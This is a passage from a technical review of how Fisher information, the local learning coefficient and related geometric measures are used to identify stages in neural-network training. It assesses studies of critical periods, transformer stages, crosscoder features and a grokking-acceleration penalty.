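Fisher information measures how much a network's predictions would change if its parameters changed slightly. It can be computed from a single checkpoint, whereas measuring how far the predictions have already moved requires comparing checkpoints. It concerns parameters and output probabilities, unlike the quantum Fisher information of a hidden layer.

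Suppose a network with parameters $w$ gives label $y$ the probability $p_w(y\mid x)$ for input $x$. Its Fisher information matrix is

$$F = \text{average of } g\,g^{\top}, \qquad g = \nabla_w \ln p_w(y\mid x),$$

where the average runs over the inputs and over labels drawn from the network's own probabilities. The gradient $g$ says how quickly the log-probability changes with each parameter. As the first section explained, a small parameter change $\delta$ alters the predictions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$.

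A network with a million parameters has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries, so researchers usually track only its trace, which is the average squared length of $g$. If we add independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to every parameter, the average divergence is about $\tfrac12 s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}F$. For a trace of 10,000 and $s = 0.001$, this is 0.005 nats.

### Which labels to use

Computing $g$ with the correct labels from the dataset, as training already does, gives a matrix that machine-learning researchers call the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain that this matrix is not an estimate of $F$, because its labels come from the dataset rather than from the model's distribution. Some statisticians use "empirical Fisher" differently, for the matrix with real inputs and model-sampled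 labels, which is $F$ as defined here.

A network with one yes-or-no output shows how much the labels matter. The network computes a score $z$, called the logit, and converts it into the probability of "yes", $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit is $1-p$ if the label is "yes" and $-p$ if it is "no". Labels drawn from the model are "yes" with probability $p$, so the Fisher information about the logit is

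$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

| Probability of "yes" | Labels drawn from the model | Dataset label is "yes" | Dataset label is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

When the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, a correctly labelled example contributes about a hundredth of the true value and a mislabelled one about a hundred times the true value. A few labelling errors can therefore dominate the empirical version late in training. The two versions agree if the data contain "yes" labels in the proportions the model predicts, but Kunstner and colleagues argue that real networks are unlikely to meet the conditions for this agreement. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) also considers the empirical version much less useful as a measure of curvature.

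Sampling the labels also lets us estimate $\mathrm{Tr}F$ from one gradient per batch. The gradients average to zero over the label draws, so the gradients of different examples cancel on average. For a batch of $B$ examples that the network processes separately, the expected squared length of the average gradient is exactly $\mathrm{Tr}F/B$, so we multiply the squared length by $B$ to get the estimate. This shortcut fails with dataset labels because their gradients share the direction that training follows.

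### Confidence lowers the trace

For a network with one yes-or-no output, the trace is the average over inputs of

$$p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla_w z\rVert^2.$$

The first factor falls from 0.25 to about 0.01 as the network's confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The trace then falls 25-fold unless the logit becomes more sensitive to the parameters.

Suppose a linear classifier gives an input a logit of 2.3, or a probability of 0.91. Doubling all its weights raises the logit to 4.6 and the probability to 0.99. The classifier still makes the same decisions, and the gradient of its logit is still the input, but this input's contribution to the Fisher trace drops by a factor of about eight. Growing confidence can therefore lower the trace without any forgetting.

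A plot of the trace should include the average of $p(1-p)$, or of $1-\sum_c p_c^2$ when there are more than two classes. If both curves fall by the same factor, confidence is enough to explain the drop in the trace.

### Critical periods and early Fisher growth

The best-known Fisher curves come from image classifiers studied between 2017 and 2020. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) used labels sampled from the model and found that the Fisher trace rose steeply early in training, then fell once accuracy was improving only slightly. They described the fall as a "forgetting" or "compression" phase in which the network removes redundant connections, but they did not separate this effect from that of the network's rising confidence in its predictions.

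Their main experiment concerned critical periods, the early stages of life in which a sensory problem can do permanent damage. For example, a kitten deprived of sight in one eye at the wrong age never fully recovers. To imitate a cataract, Achille and colleagues blurred the CIFAR-10 training images by shrinking them to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again, then removed the blur and trained for another 160 epochs. If the blur had lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error remained higher than that of a network trained on unblurred images, and could be three times as high.

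They also blurred the images for only 40 epochs, starting at different times. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30 and negligible when it began late. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels caused no lasting harm, and replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Critical periods also appeared with a constant learning rate, so a falling learning rate can't be the only cause.

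Sensitivity to blur closely followed the Fisher trace of a network trained without blur. Gradients computed with the true labels showed no clear trend in norm or covariance, so the choice of labels mattered. The match is interesting, but both curves have a single peak during the period of fastest learning, when many other quantities also peak.

How the Fisher information is divided between layers is better evidence of a lasting change than the trace. Networks trained on clear images had most of it in their middle layers, while a long period of blur shifted it towards the top layers. The middle layers recovered their share only if the blur ended early. For any one input, the factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies every layer's contribution equally, so confidence affects these shares much less than it affects the trace.

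In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) found that with a learning rate far below the best value, the trace rose sharply in the first epochs and the network later overfitted. They measured the trace when the training loss reached a set threshold, which took two to seven epochs. Across learning rates and batch sizes, runs with a higher trace at that point ended with lower test accuracy.

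They then added a penalty on the trace to the loss, to test whether the trace was responsible for the accuracy gap between learning rates. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 76.9% accuracy with the best learning rate and 71.3% with a much smaller one. Adding the penalty at the smaller rate raised accuracy to 79.7%. The penalty had to start early in training to close the gap.

This intervention is much stronger evidence than the correlation. But the benefit may not be specific to Fisher information, because a similar penalty with labels drawn uniformly at random reached 79.8%. Both penalties limit the size of gradients that do not depend on the correct labels. Jastrzębski and colleagues also found that the Fisher penalty slowed learning on mislabelled examples more than on correctly labelled ones, which could explain why it reduces overfitting.

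Neither line of work shows that the trace directly measures how well a network will generalise. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) say that Fisher information alone doesn't directly measure generalisation, and they need further assumptions about the training algorithm to connect the two.

### Fisher width at equal loss

*Loss-Parameterized Fisher Width Along Learning Trajectories* (Ky, 2026) examines how much a Fisher curve adds to the loss curve. The paper tracks Fisher width, which is defined for a set of possible parameter changes. Multiplying each change by the square root of the Fisher matrix stretches the set, so that changes with a larger effect on the predictions become longer. Fisher width is the average reach of the stretched set along random Gaussian vectors.

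If the set contains every change of length 1 or less, the width is between about 0.80 and 1 times the square root of the trace, so it adds little information beyond the trace. For example, a Fisher matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue of 100 and a matrix with a hundred eigenvalues of 1 both have a trace of 100, and their widths are about 8 and 10. Other sets, such as changes to only a few parameters, can give widths that depend less closely on the trace.

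Ky compared optimisers at equal loss rather than equal step counts. In logistic regression with 30 parameters, noisy gradient descent, natural gradient descent and Adam had average widths within about 1% of ordinary gradient descent's. In a small neural network with two hidden layers, ordinary and stochastic gradient descent stayed close together, but Adam followed a clearly different curve. The network results use only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix.

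Ky also proves that the trace can fall without forgetting. In an idealised logistic regression with unlimited data and no labelling errors, gradient descent turns the weights towards the correct direction and increases their size without limit, so the predictions become more accurate and more confident. Late in training, the width is proportional to the square root of the loss. Plotting a Fisher measure against the loss as well as against training steps would show whether a supposed phase is more than a change in the loss.

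The eigenvalue spectrum of the Fisher matrix can also create phases in training. Tamamori (2026), in *Geometry of learning dynamics*, trained a small associative memory, a network that stores patterns and recalls them from partial input. When one Fisher eigenvalue dominated, gradient descent first made progress along the corresponding direction for about 25 steps, then slowly adjusted the other directions. When the spectrum was more even, both happened together. With the dominant eigenvalue, the path through parameter space was 8.9 times as long as the straight line between its endpoints. Natural gradient descent, which corrects each step using the inverse of the Fisher matrix, took an almost straight path.

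### What a zero in the Fisher matrix hides

Classical statistics assumes that every parameter change alters the predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is invertible everywhere. Any other model is singular. Neural networks are singular, as the rescaled rectified linear unit in the first section shows.

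In a regular model with $n$ examples, the uncertainty about the parameters approaches a Gaussian distribution with covariance $F^{-1}/n$. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) points out that this result fails for neural networks, where the inverse may not exist.

The Fisher matrix also doesn't measure how flat a flat direction is. Suppose a one-parameter network is trained to output 0 with a squared-error loss. If its output is $w$, the loss is $w^2$, and the Fisher information at the minimum is positive. If its output is $w^2$, the loss is $w^4$. The derivative of the output is then zero at $w=0$, so the Fisher information there is zero, as it would be for a parameter the network never uses.

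The local learning coefficient separates these cases by measuring how quickly the set of parameters with loss at most $\epsilon$ shrinks as $\epsilon$ decreases. This set is the interval $[-\epsilon^{1/2}, \epsilon^{1/2}]$ for $w^2$ and $[-\epsilon^{1/4}, \epsilon^{1/4}]$ for $w^4$. The coefficient is the exponent of $\epsilon$, so it is $1/2$ for $w^2$ and $1/4$ for $w^4$.

| Loss near the minimum | Fisher information there | Length of the range with loss at most $\epsilon$ | Local learning coefficient |
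|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | Positive | $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $100w^2$ | 100 times larger | $0.2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 0 | $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |
| $w$ has no effect | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |

The second row shows that the coefficient does not measure curvature. A steeper valley contains fewer good parameters than a flatter one, but as the loss threshold falls, their number shrinks at the same rate in both.

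With many parameters, the range becomes a volume $V(\epsilon)$, and near a minimum

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\Big)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that only adds a slowly changing correction. If the loss is a sum of separate terms for each parameter, their contributions add up, so $w_1^2+w_2^4+w_3^4$ has a coefficient of 1. A regular model with $d$ parameters always has $d/2$. Lau and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ as a cost in bits: once the allowed error is small, halving it requires about $\lambda$ more bits to specify the parameters.

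### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

Nobody can compute this volume directly for a real network. Lau and colleagues instead start at a checkpoint $w^*$ and let the parameters wander nearby, visiting each setting with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-t\,L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $L$ is the loss. The number $t$ sets how strongly the sampler prefers low losses, and $\gamma$ is the strength of a tether to the checkpoint. The estimate is

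$$\hat\lambda = t\,\big(\text{average loss during sampling} - L(w^*)\big).$$

If the loss is $|w|^k$ and there is no tether, the average of $tL$ is exactly $1/k$. This gives the expected values of 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$.

At each step, the sampler, called stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, moves the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on a random batch, pulls them towards the checkpoint and adds random noise. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the sampler 20 separate times at every checkpoint of a small language model, for 200 steps each time. This took about 200 GPU hours in total.

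The tether introduces a bias that is easy to calculate. For a direction with loss $\tfrac12 hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, the expected estimate is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{th}{th+\gamma}.$$

With $t=20$ and $\gamma=100$, close to the settings Hoogland and colleagues report, a direction with curvature 5 contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2, so a quadratic direction looks like a quartic one. A direction with curvature 500 contributes 0.495, and one with curvature 0.05 contributes 0.005. The estimate is therefore closer to a count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold set by $\gamma/t$. It can change during training because curvatures cross this threshold, even if the true coefficient stays the same.

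### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about three million parameters. They smoothed the curve of the estimated local learning coefficient and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model that coincided with each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned |
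|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were only 0.3 nats from the best possible match to the statistics of token pairs. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to share information during LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. The coefficient fell during LM3, as part of this circuit formed. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between the heads might explain the fall, but they have not established this.

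The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, which differed in their initial parameters and batches. The last stage split in two in three of the runs. The boundaries between stages also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, how flat the curve must be to count as level, and whether the slope is taken against steps or their logarithm. The runs support the general order of the stages more strongly than their exact timing.

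Hoogland and colleagues also found five stages in a smaller transformer that learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. In the third and fourth stages, the local learning coefficient fell sharply as many normalisation weights shrank to zero, which left the outputs insensitive to many other parameters. During this compression, the model kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones. The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, showed only one of the four boundaries between stages. They compared these Hessian measures with the coefficient only for the regression model.

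### Later studies of stages

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same three-million-parameter design in four training runs. They perturbed the weights of each attention head and measured how changes in the overall loss covaried with changes in the loss on particular tokens. This gave each token in context 16 numbers, one per head. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence separated from the others while the induction circuit formed. The method also revealed a group of spaces and line breaks that earlier work on the model had missed. These results add detail to the stages but don't show that larger models have them.

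Lee, Smith and colleagues studied how much one training example affects the loss on another. In a small network that learned facts about animals and plants, examples about dogs first helped it learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same examples hindered that learning. Their influence peaked as the network began to learn each new distinction. Leaving an example out for a short period had the largest effect around the peak in its influence, which is direct evidence that timing matters. In language models, the influence of structural tokens such as brackets also changed abruptly around known transitions.

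Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the local learning coefficient to reinforcement learning. They trained an agent to find cheese in a grid, with the cheese in the top-left corner about a third of the time. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition, the shortfall from the best possible reward dropped sharply while the estimated coefficient rose.

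### Disputes over the sampler

Poor sampler settings can ruin an estimate. Hoogland and colleagues show that the sampler can diverge if its gradient steps are too large, or fail to converge in the allotted time if they are too small. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, the sampler can move away to a better solution. Settings that work for the final checkpoint may fail for earlier ones.

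The theoretically recommended value is $t = n/\ln n$ for $n$ training examples, or about 72,000 for a million examples. Hoogland and colleagues found this impractical and used the batch size of 100 in place of $n$, which gives $t \approx 21.7$. Their estimates therefore describe a much wider neighbourhood than estimates at the recommended value would.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) compared estimates of the local learning coefficient with known theoretical values. For two-layer linear networks of limited rank, the estimates followed the predicted curve but were about 11% too low at full rank. For polynomials fitted to inputs between −1 and 1 or in a narrower interval, the estimates were below the theoretical value of about half the degree.

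Lakkapragada attributes the polynomial results to restricted inputs making different coefficients produce the same function. That can't be right, because a polynomial's values on any interval determine all its coefficients. The tether is a more likely cause. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the average of $x^{40}$ is about $2\times10^{-14}$, so the loss has almost no curvature along the coefficient of $x^{20}$, which contributes nothing to the estimate at practical settings. Narrower intervals reduce the curvature further, which fits the results.

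Checkpoints in the middle of training pose another difficulty, because the theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates what happens on a plain slope with no curvature. The sampler drifts downhill and finds lower losses than at the checkpoint, so the expected estimate is negative:

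$$-\frac{t^2\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

With $t=20$, $\gamma=100$ and a gradient of length 1, the estimate is −4, although a true coefficient can never be negative.

An alternative is $t^2$ times the variance of the loss during sampling. At a minimum of the loss, this approaches the same value, and it doesn't require the loss at the checkpoint. But random batches add variation, so Cai evaluates the loss several times at each setting of the parameters and subtracts the variation between repeats. In five small networks trained on MNIST, the corrected measure dipped in the middle of training and then rose. The uncorrected variance kept falling from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in every run, and batch noise made up 77.5% of it at epoch 40.

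Noise in the loss evaluations can thus hide a turning point, but these numbers don't apply directly to the curves from Hoogland and colleagues. Their estimator uses the average loss, in which such noise tends to cancel. Cai's correction doesn't remove the effect of the slope or the extra wandering that noisy gradients cause in the sampler. The slope adds the same amount to the variance-based estimate as it subtracts from the one based on average loss.

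In response to the concern about unfinished checkpoints, Hoogland and colleagues report that their estimates are stable throughout training if the tether is strong enough. Changing the batch size had little effect in the regression model. They also use the same sequence of random noise at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve without changing its overall shape. The tether still biases the estimates, though, and they regard the method's apparent success away from minima as an open problem. Recomputing a curve with several values of $t$ and $\gamma$ would show which of its features persist across those values.

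### Does a Bayesian theory describe gradient descent?

The coefficient comes from a theory of Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over all possible parameters. With $n$ examples, a region of parameters with loss $L$ and coefficient $\lambda$ has a free energy of approximately

$$nL + \lambda\ln n,$$

and regions with lower free energy receive more probability. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 5,090 and 5,360, so the simple solution is preferred. With 100,000 examples, they are about 50,120 and 49,580, and the preference has switched. The theory therefore predicts sudden moves from simple solutions to more accurate, complex ones.

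Gradient descent instead follows one setting of the parameters, and its result depends on choices that don't appear in this formula. Lau and colleagues found that an image classifier ended with a lower estimated coefficient when they used a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, even though most runs reached nearly zero training loss. A Bayesian account of training would have to explain these differences.

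Elliott and colleagues and Lee, Smith and colleagues treat Bayesian inference as an idealised model of training, derive predictions from it and test them on real networks. They don't claim that the two processes are the same. Hoogland and colleagues add that earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues found sudden transitions in small autoencoders under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent, but say that the general connection between the two "remains to be understood".

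This is a reasonable approach, but its main prediction so far is not very specific, because theories of deep linear networks, which don't use Bayesian inference, also predict that training moves from simple to more complex solutions. Decreases in the local learning coefficient are harder to explain. A lower coefficient at the same loss would reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that no current theory fully accounts for the stages in which the coefficient falls.

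Lakkapragada tried a more demanding test, using the change in free energy to predict how long a network takes to grok. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and the change in free energy was only weakly related to the time they took. A second test, on tiny networks that pass through several transitions, was inconclusive because the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. The formula behind the prediction comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states. Lakkapragada compared only the states before and after the transition, and lists measuring the barrier as future work.

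## Checking what a geometric change explains

A bend in the curve of effective rank, soft entropy or Fisher information during training doesn't alone explain what the network learned. A researcher who wants to use the bend as an explanation should first check that it marks a real phase and that other measures show it. The researcher also needs independent evidence of what the network learned at that time, and should test whether the measure predicts anything that loss, model size and training time don't. The last check is to change the geometry directly and see whether learning changes too.

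### Is there a phase at all?

Change-point algorithms divide a series of checkpoints into segments. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applies one called PELT to 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M, at training steps that roughly double each time. The paper measures how steeply the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the activations rises from layer to layer. PELT placed a boundary at step 256, after which the average steepness was 67% higher.

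These algorithms can also find a boundary in a curve that has no phases. Suppose a measure rises by the same amount at each of 19 checkpoints. Two flat segments fit this curve with 75% less squared error than a single flat line, and the fit is best when the second segment starts at the tenth or eleventh checkpoint. In the Pythia series, the tenth checkpoint is step 256. The real curve was fairly level until step 128 and then rose sharply. That shape is better evidence of a transition than the boundary is.

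The spacing of checkpoints can make a gradual process look sudden. If a quantity approaches its final value exponentially, the step number grows about 22-fold between 10% and 90% of the change, which spans only four or five checkpoints if they are saved at doubling intervals. A test for this is to fit a smooth curve, add random variation as large as the differences between training runs, and run the change-point algorithm on many such simulated curves. The boundary found in the real data should be sharper than nearly all the simulated ones. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) looks for changes in how much better a model predicts grammatical sentences than ungrammatical ones, and interprets each change point as a qualitative transition. That interpretation is safe only if a smooth curve fits the data clearly worse than a curve with a change point.

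He and colleagues used a stricter test to date the reorganisation of Pythia's unembedding matrix. They tracked six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints and calculated the share of each measure's total change that fell within a given window of training. The window's score is the geometric mean of the six shares. If all six shares are 30%, the score is 0.30. If one is only 1% and the others stay at 30%, the score drops to 0.17. They then shifted each measure in time independently, which keeps the shape of each curve but breaks the alignment between them. They chose the window whose real score most exceeded its scores from the shifted curves.

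This test shows that the changes coincide but doesn't explain why. Pythia's learning-rate warmup ends at step 1,430, inside the window, which runs from about step 512 to step 1,600. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) starts its analysis at step 7,000 so that even the earlier checkpoints it needs for comparison, which come from step 2,000 or later, fall after the warmup. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) describes four phases in how closely repeated Pythia runs agree. Almost nothing changes in the first phase, which lasts until about step 16, and the paper suggests that the tiny learning rate may be why.

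A phase should also recur in repeated runs. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) estimates when induction heads emerge by fitting straight segments to a curve, and the estimates agreed closely across three seeds in six training configurations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a discontinuity at about steps 230–250 in all five runs. Several measures of the generated text changed at once, including word length and the variety of incorrect words. These measures all describe the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement between runs. Averaging the runs can hide jumps that happen at different steps.

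Researchers should write down a rule for setting phase boundaries before they look at behaviour, such as placing a boundary at the highest point of a curve smoothed in a stated way. If 20 skills appear at random times and a phase covers a tenth of the time axis, there is an 88% chance that at least one skill appears during the phase. A researcher who picks the skill afterwards will therefore usually find a match.

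### Do other measures show the same change?

OLMo 2 is a good test case because the spectral study by Li and colleagues and the soft-entropy study by Conklin and colleagues both tracked its checkpoints. Both studies found expansion and then contraction in the 7B model. For the 1B model, Li and colleagues report the same phases, but Conklin and colleagues saw expansion followed by oscillation, without lasting compression. The results also differ for Pythia-6.9B, which contracts by effective rank but is still expanding late in training by soft entropy.

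The conflict over the 1B model may be smaller than it looks. Li and colleagues note in their fine-tuning experiment that the 1B model's effective rank rises with longer pretraining. A late rise fits the soft-entropy result better than a final contraction does. The 7B model also expanded again after its first contraction, so any comparison has to cover the same stretch of training.

The two studies also made different choices:

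| Choice | Spectral study | Soft-entropy study |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Final token of each text | Every token |
| Layers | Last layer, with checks on others | Average over all layers |
| Vector length | Kept | Discarded |
| Centring | Yes | No |
| Quantity | Spread of all representations | Part of the spread that token labels explain |

The choice of layers is the least likely explanation, since Li and colleagues found their phases in intermediate layers too. Vector length could matter more. Suppose representations all have length 1 and are spread equally among four perpendicular axes, pointing both ways along each. The effective rank is 4. If the representations along one axis grow to length 3, that axis then accounts for three quarters of the variance, and the effective rank drops to 2.3. Soft entropy stays the same because no representation has changed direction.

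The natural counterpart of effective rank is overall soft entropy, not complexity. Complexity is the overall soft entropy minus the average soft entropy within each token's group, so it can fall even when the representations spread out. For example, if the overall soft entropy rises from 0.80 to 0.85 while the within-group average rises from 0.70 to 0.78, complexity falls from 0.10 to 0.07.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by saving every token's representation in every layer of each OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, using the same texts throughout. They could then compute the effective rank for final tokens and for all tokens, in the last layer and averaged over layers, with vectors at their original length and scaled to length 1, which gives eight curves. Soft entropy always discards length, so it gives four curves, each of which splits into the overall value and the part that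 token labels explain. If changing one choice reverses the late trend, that choice can account for the disagreement. If effective rank and overall soft entropy still disagree when all these choices match, the next things to check are centring and then the estimators. The 7B model can serve as a control because its published curves agree.

### What did the model learn at that time?

Even if all the measures agree, they show only that the cloud of representations changed shape. Sparse autoencoders can show what the cloud contains. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns.

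Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint are hard to match with one another. A crosscoder avoids the problem by sharing one dictionary between all the checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. They approximate the representation of token $x$ at checkpoint $t$ as

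$$a_t(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_{i,t} + b_t,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ responds to the token, $d_{i,t}$ is the feature's direction at that checkpoint and $b_t$ is a constant. A penalty shrinks $d_{i,t}$ towards zero wherever the feature isn't useful, so its length shows how strong the feature is at each checkpoint.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Others began to form around step 1,000. Most features also rotated sharply at about that step, to directions nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000–5,000, while induction features and features that depend on wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Deleting a few tens of features disrupted performance on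 tasks such as subject–verb agreement, which links the features to the model's behaviour.

Before the turning point, the models mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. This fits the early collapse in effective rank, when OLMo 2 7B produces repetitive text.

Ge and colleagues also estimated the total number of dimensions the features occupy. Two equally strong features count as two dimensions if they are perpendicular and as one if they are parallel. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the layer's dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues call their two stages "deeply consistent" with the fitting phase and later compression phase of the information bottleneck theory. That is hard to accept, because here the fall comes first. The result agrees better with the early collapse and expansion in the spectral study. The spectral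 study's late contraction has no clear counterpart, since Ge and colleagues describe only one general turning point, near step 1,000.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares Pythia checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Early features detected particular word pieces, such as "-ans" in "vans". Later ones covered grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, and this shift continued after accuracy had levelled off. What a model represents can therefore change without a visible change in its accuracy curve.

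Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, instead trained a separate autoencoder at each of seven Pythia checkpoints and matched features that respond to the same tokens. They report that new features appeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. The checkpoint spacing probably inflates this ratio, because the first interval is 1,000 steps and the second is 9,000. Equal numbers of new features in both would produce a ninefold difference in rate.

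Their ablation has a better control. Removing 51 long-lasting features from Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90 nats, while removing 49 similar features that had lasted less long raised it by 0.57 nats. The uncertainty ranges for these increases overlap, but the gap was much clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats.

A jump in accuracy can reflect a change in the unembedding matrix rather than in the representations. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B wrongly gives "is" a higher score than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the final checkpoint's unembedding matrix to the same hidden state, "are" scored higher. In small models, raising only that matrix's learning rate shortened the delay between when a classifier could read the answer from the hidden state and when the model produced it. Researchers who link a phase to a skill should use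 such a classifier as well as scoring the model's answers.

### Does the measure predict anything new?

To check whether effective rank and accuracy correlate only because both change with training time, one can compute a partial correlation, which removes the part that time explains:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose effective rank and accuracy have a correlation of −0.80, within the range Li and colleagues report for SciQ. If the logarithm of training time correlates at −0.85 with effective rank and 0.90 with accuracy, the partial correlation between effective rank and accuracy, controlling for the logarithm of training time, is only −0.15.

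Conklin and colleagues adjusted for parameter count in this way when they compared finished models, but model size is only one of the obvious predictors. Loss on a common set of texts should be another, measured per character or byte because the models split text into different tokens.

The baseline for predicting a specific skill can also be strong. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula that predicts when induction heads form from batch size and context length, without any geometric measurement. To be useful, a geometric warning sign would have to be more accurate than this formula or work where the formula fails.

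Stecher and colleagues come closer to a real prediction by using features' responses to text at step 1,000 to predict which features would last. Given a random pair of one feature that lasted and one that didn't, their model ranked the lasting one higher about 80% of the time. The range of tokens that a feature responds to was one of the two strongest predictors, so a new predictor should outperform a baseline that uses only that range.

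Any such test should hold out whole training runs or model families, not just single checkpoints.

### Changing the geometry directly

An intervention can show whether geometry affects learning or merely changes along with it. Krishnagopal's path-shortening optimiser is one example, although it did not improve accuracy. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, tried to bring grokking forward by reducing the dimension of a network's hidden layers. The method adds a penalty to the loss for each layer,

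$$s\sum_{i>d^*}\lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the covariance eigenvalues in descending order, $d^*$ is the number of directions that escape the penalty and $s$ is its strength.

The networks learned to add and divide modulo 97 and to combine permutations of five objects, training on 30% of the possible examples. In the main experiments on fully connected networks, the penalty began at step 2,000 so that the networks could fit the training data first. The controls were the same networks without the penalty. The table gives the average step at which runs grokked, with the best penalty settings. The average counts runs that never grokked at the maximum training time, which was 500,000 steps for fully connected networks and 200,000 for transformers.

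| Network | Task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Addition | 362,000 | 6,900 |
| Fully connected | Division | 331,000 | 8,400 |
| Fully connected | Permutations | 300,000 | 12,800 |
| Transformer | Addition | 66,000 | 33,000 |
| Transformer | Division | 89,000 | 49,000 |
| Transformer | Permutations | 73,000 | 49,000 |

The speed-up on addition is convincing because all ten fully connected networks grokked at every target from 2 to 64 directions. The other results depend more on the settings, which Kazanskii chose by test performance because the study has no separate validation set. On permutations, fully connected networks with a weaker penalty averaged between 149,000 and 274,000 steps, much closer to the result without a penalty.

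Dimension fell before grokking in every successful run, but the fall alone was not enough to cause grokking promptly. In fully connected networks without the penalty, the participation ratio of the last hidden layer fell below half its initial value at about step 19,000. The networks that grokked did so about 264,000 steps later. With the penalty, the lag shrank to 2,000–3,000 steps.

The penalty may also work through something other than dimension, because it depends on the amount of variance as well as its distribution. For eigenvalues of 5, 1, 1 and 1 and a target of one direction, the penalty equals $3s$. Halving every activation reduces it to $0.75s$ but leaves the participation ratio at 2.29. These networks normalise their hidden layers, which limits shrinking, but training can still lower the penalty by making all representations more alike. Kazanskii found that neighbouring representations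 moved closer together as soon as the penalty began, even when scaled to equal length, so shrinking activations can't be the whole explanation.

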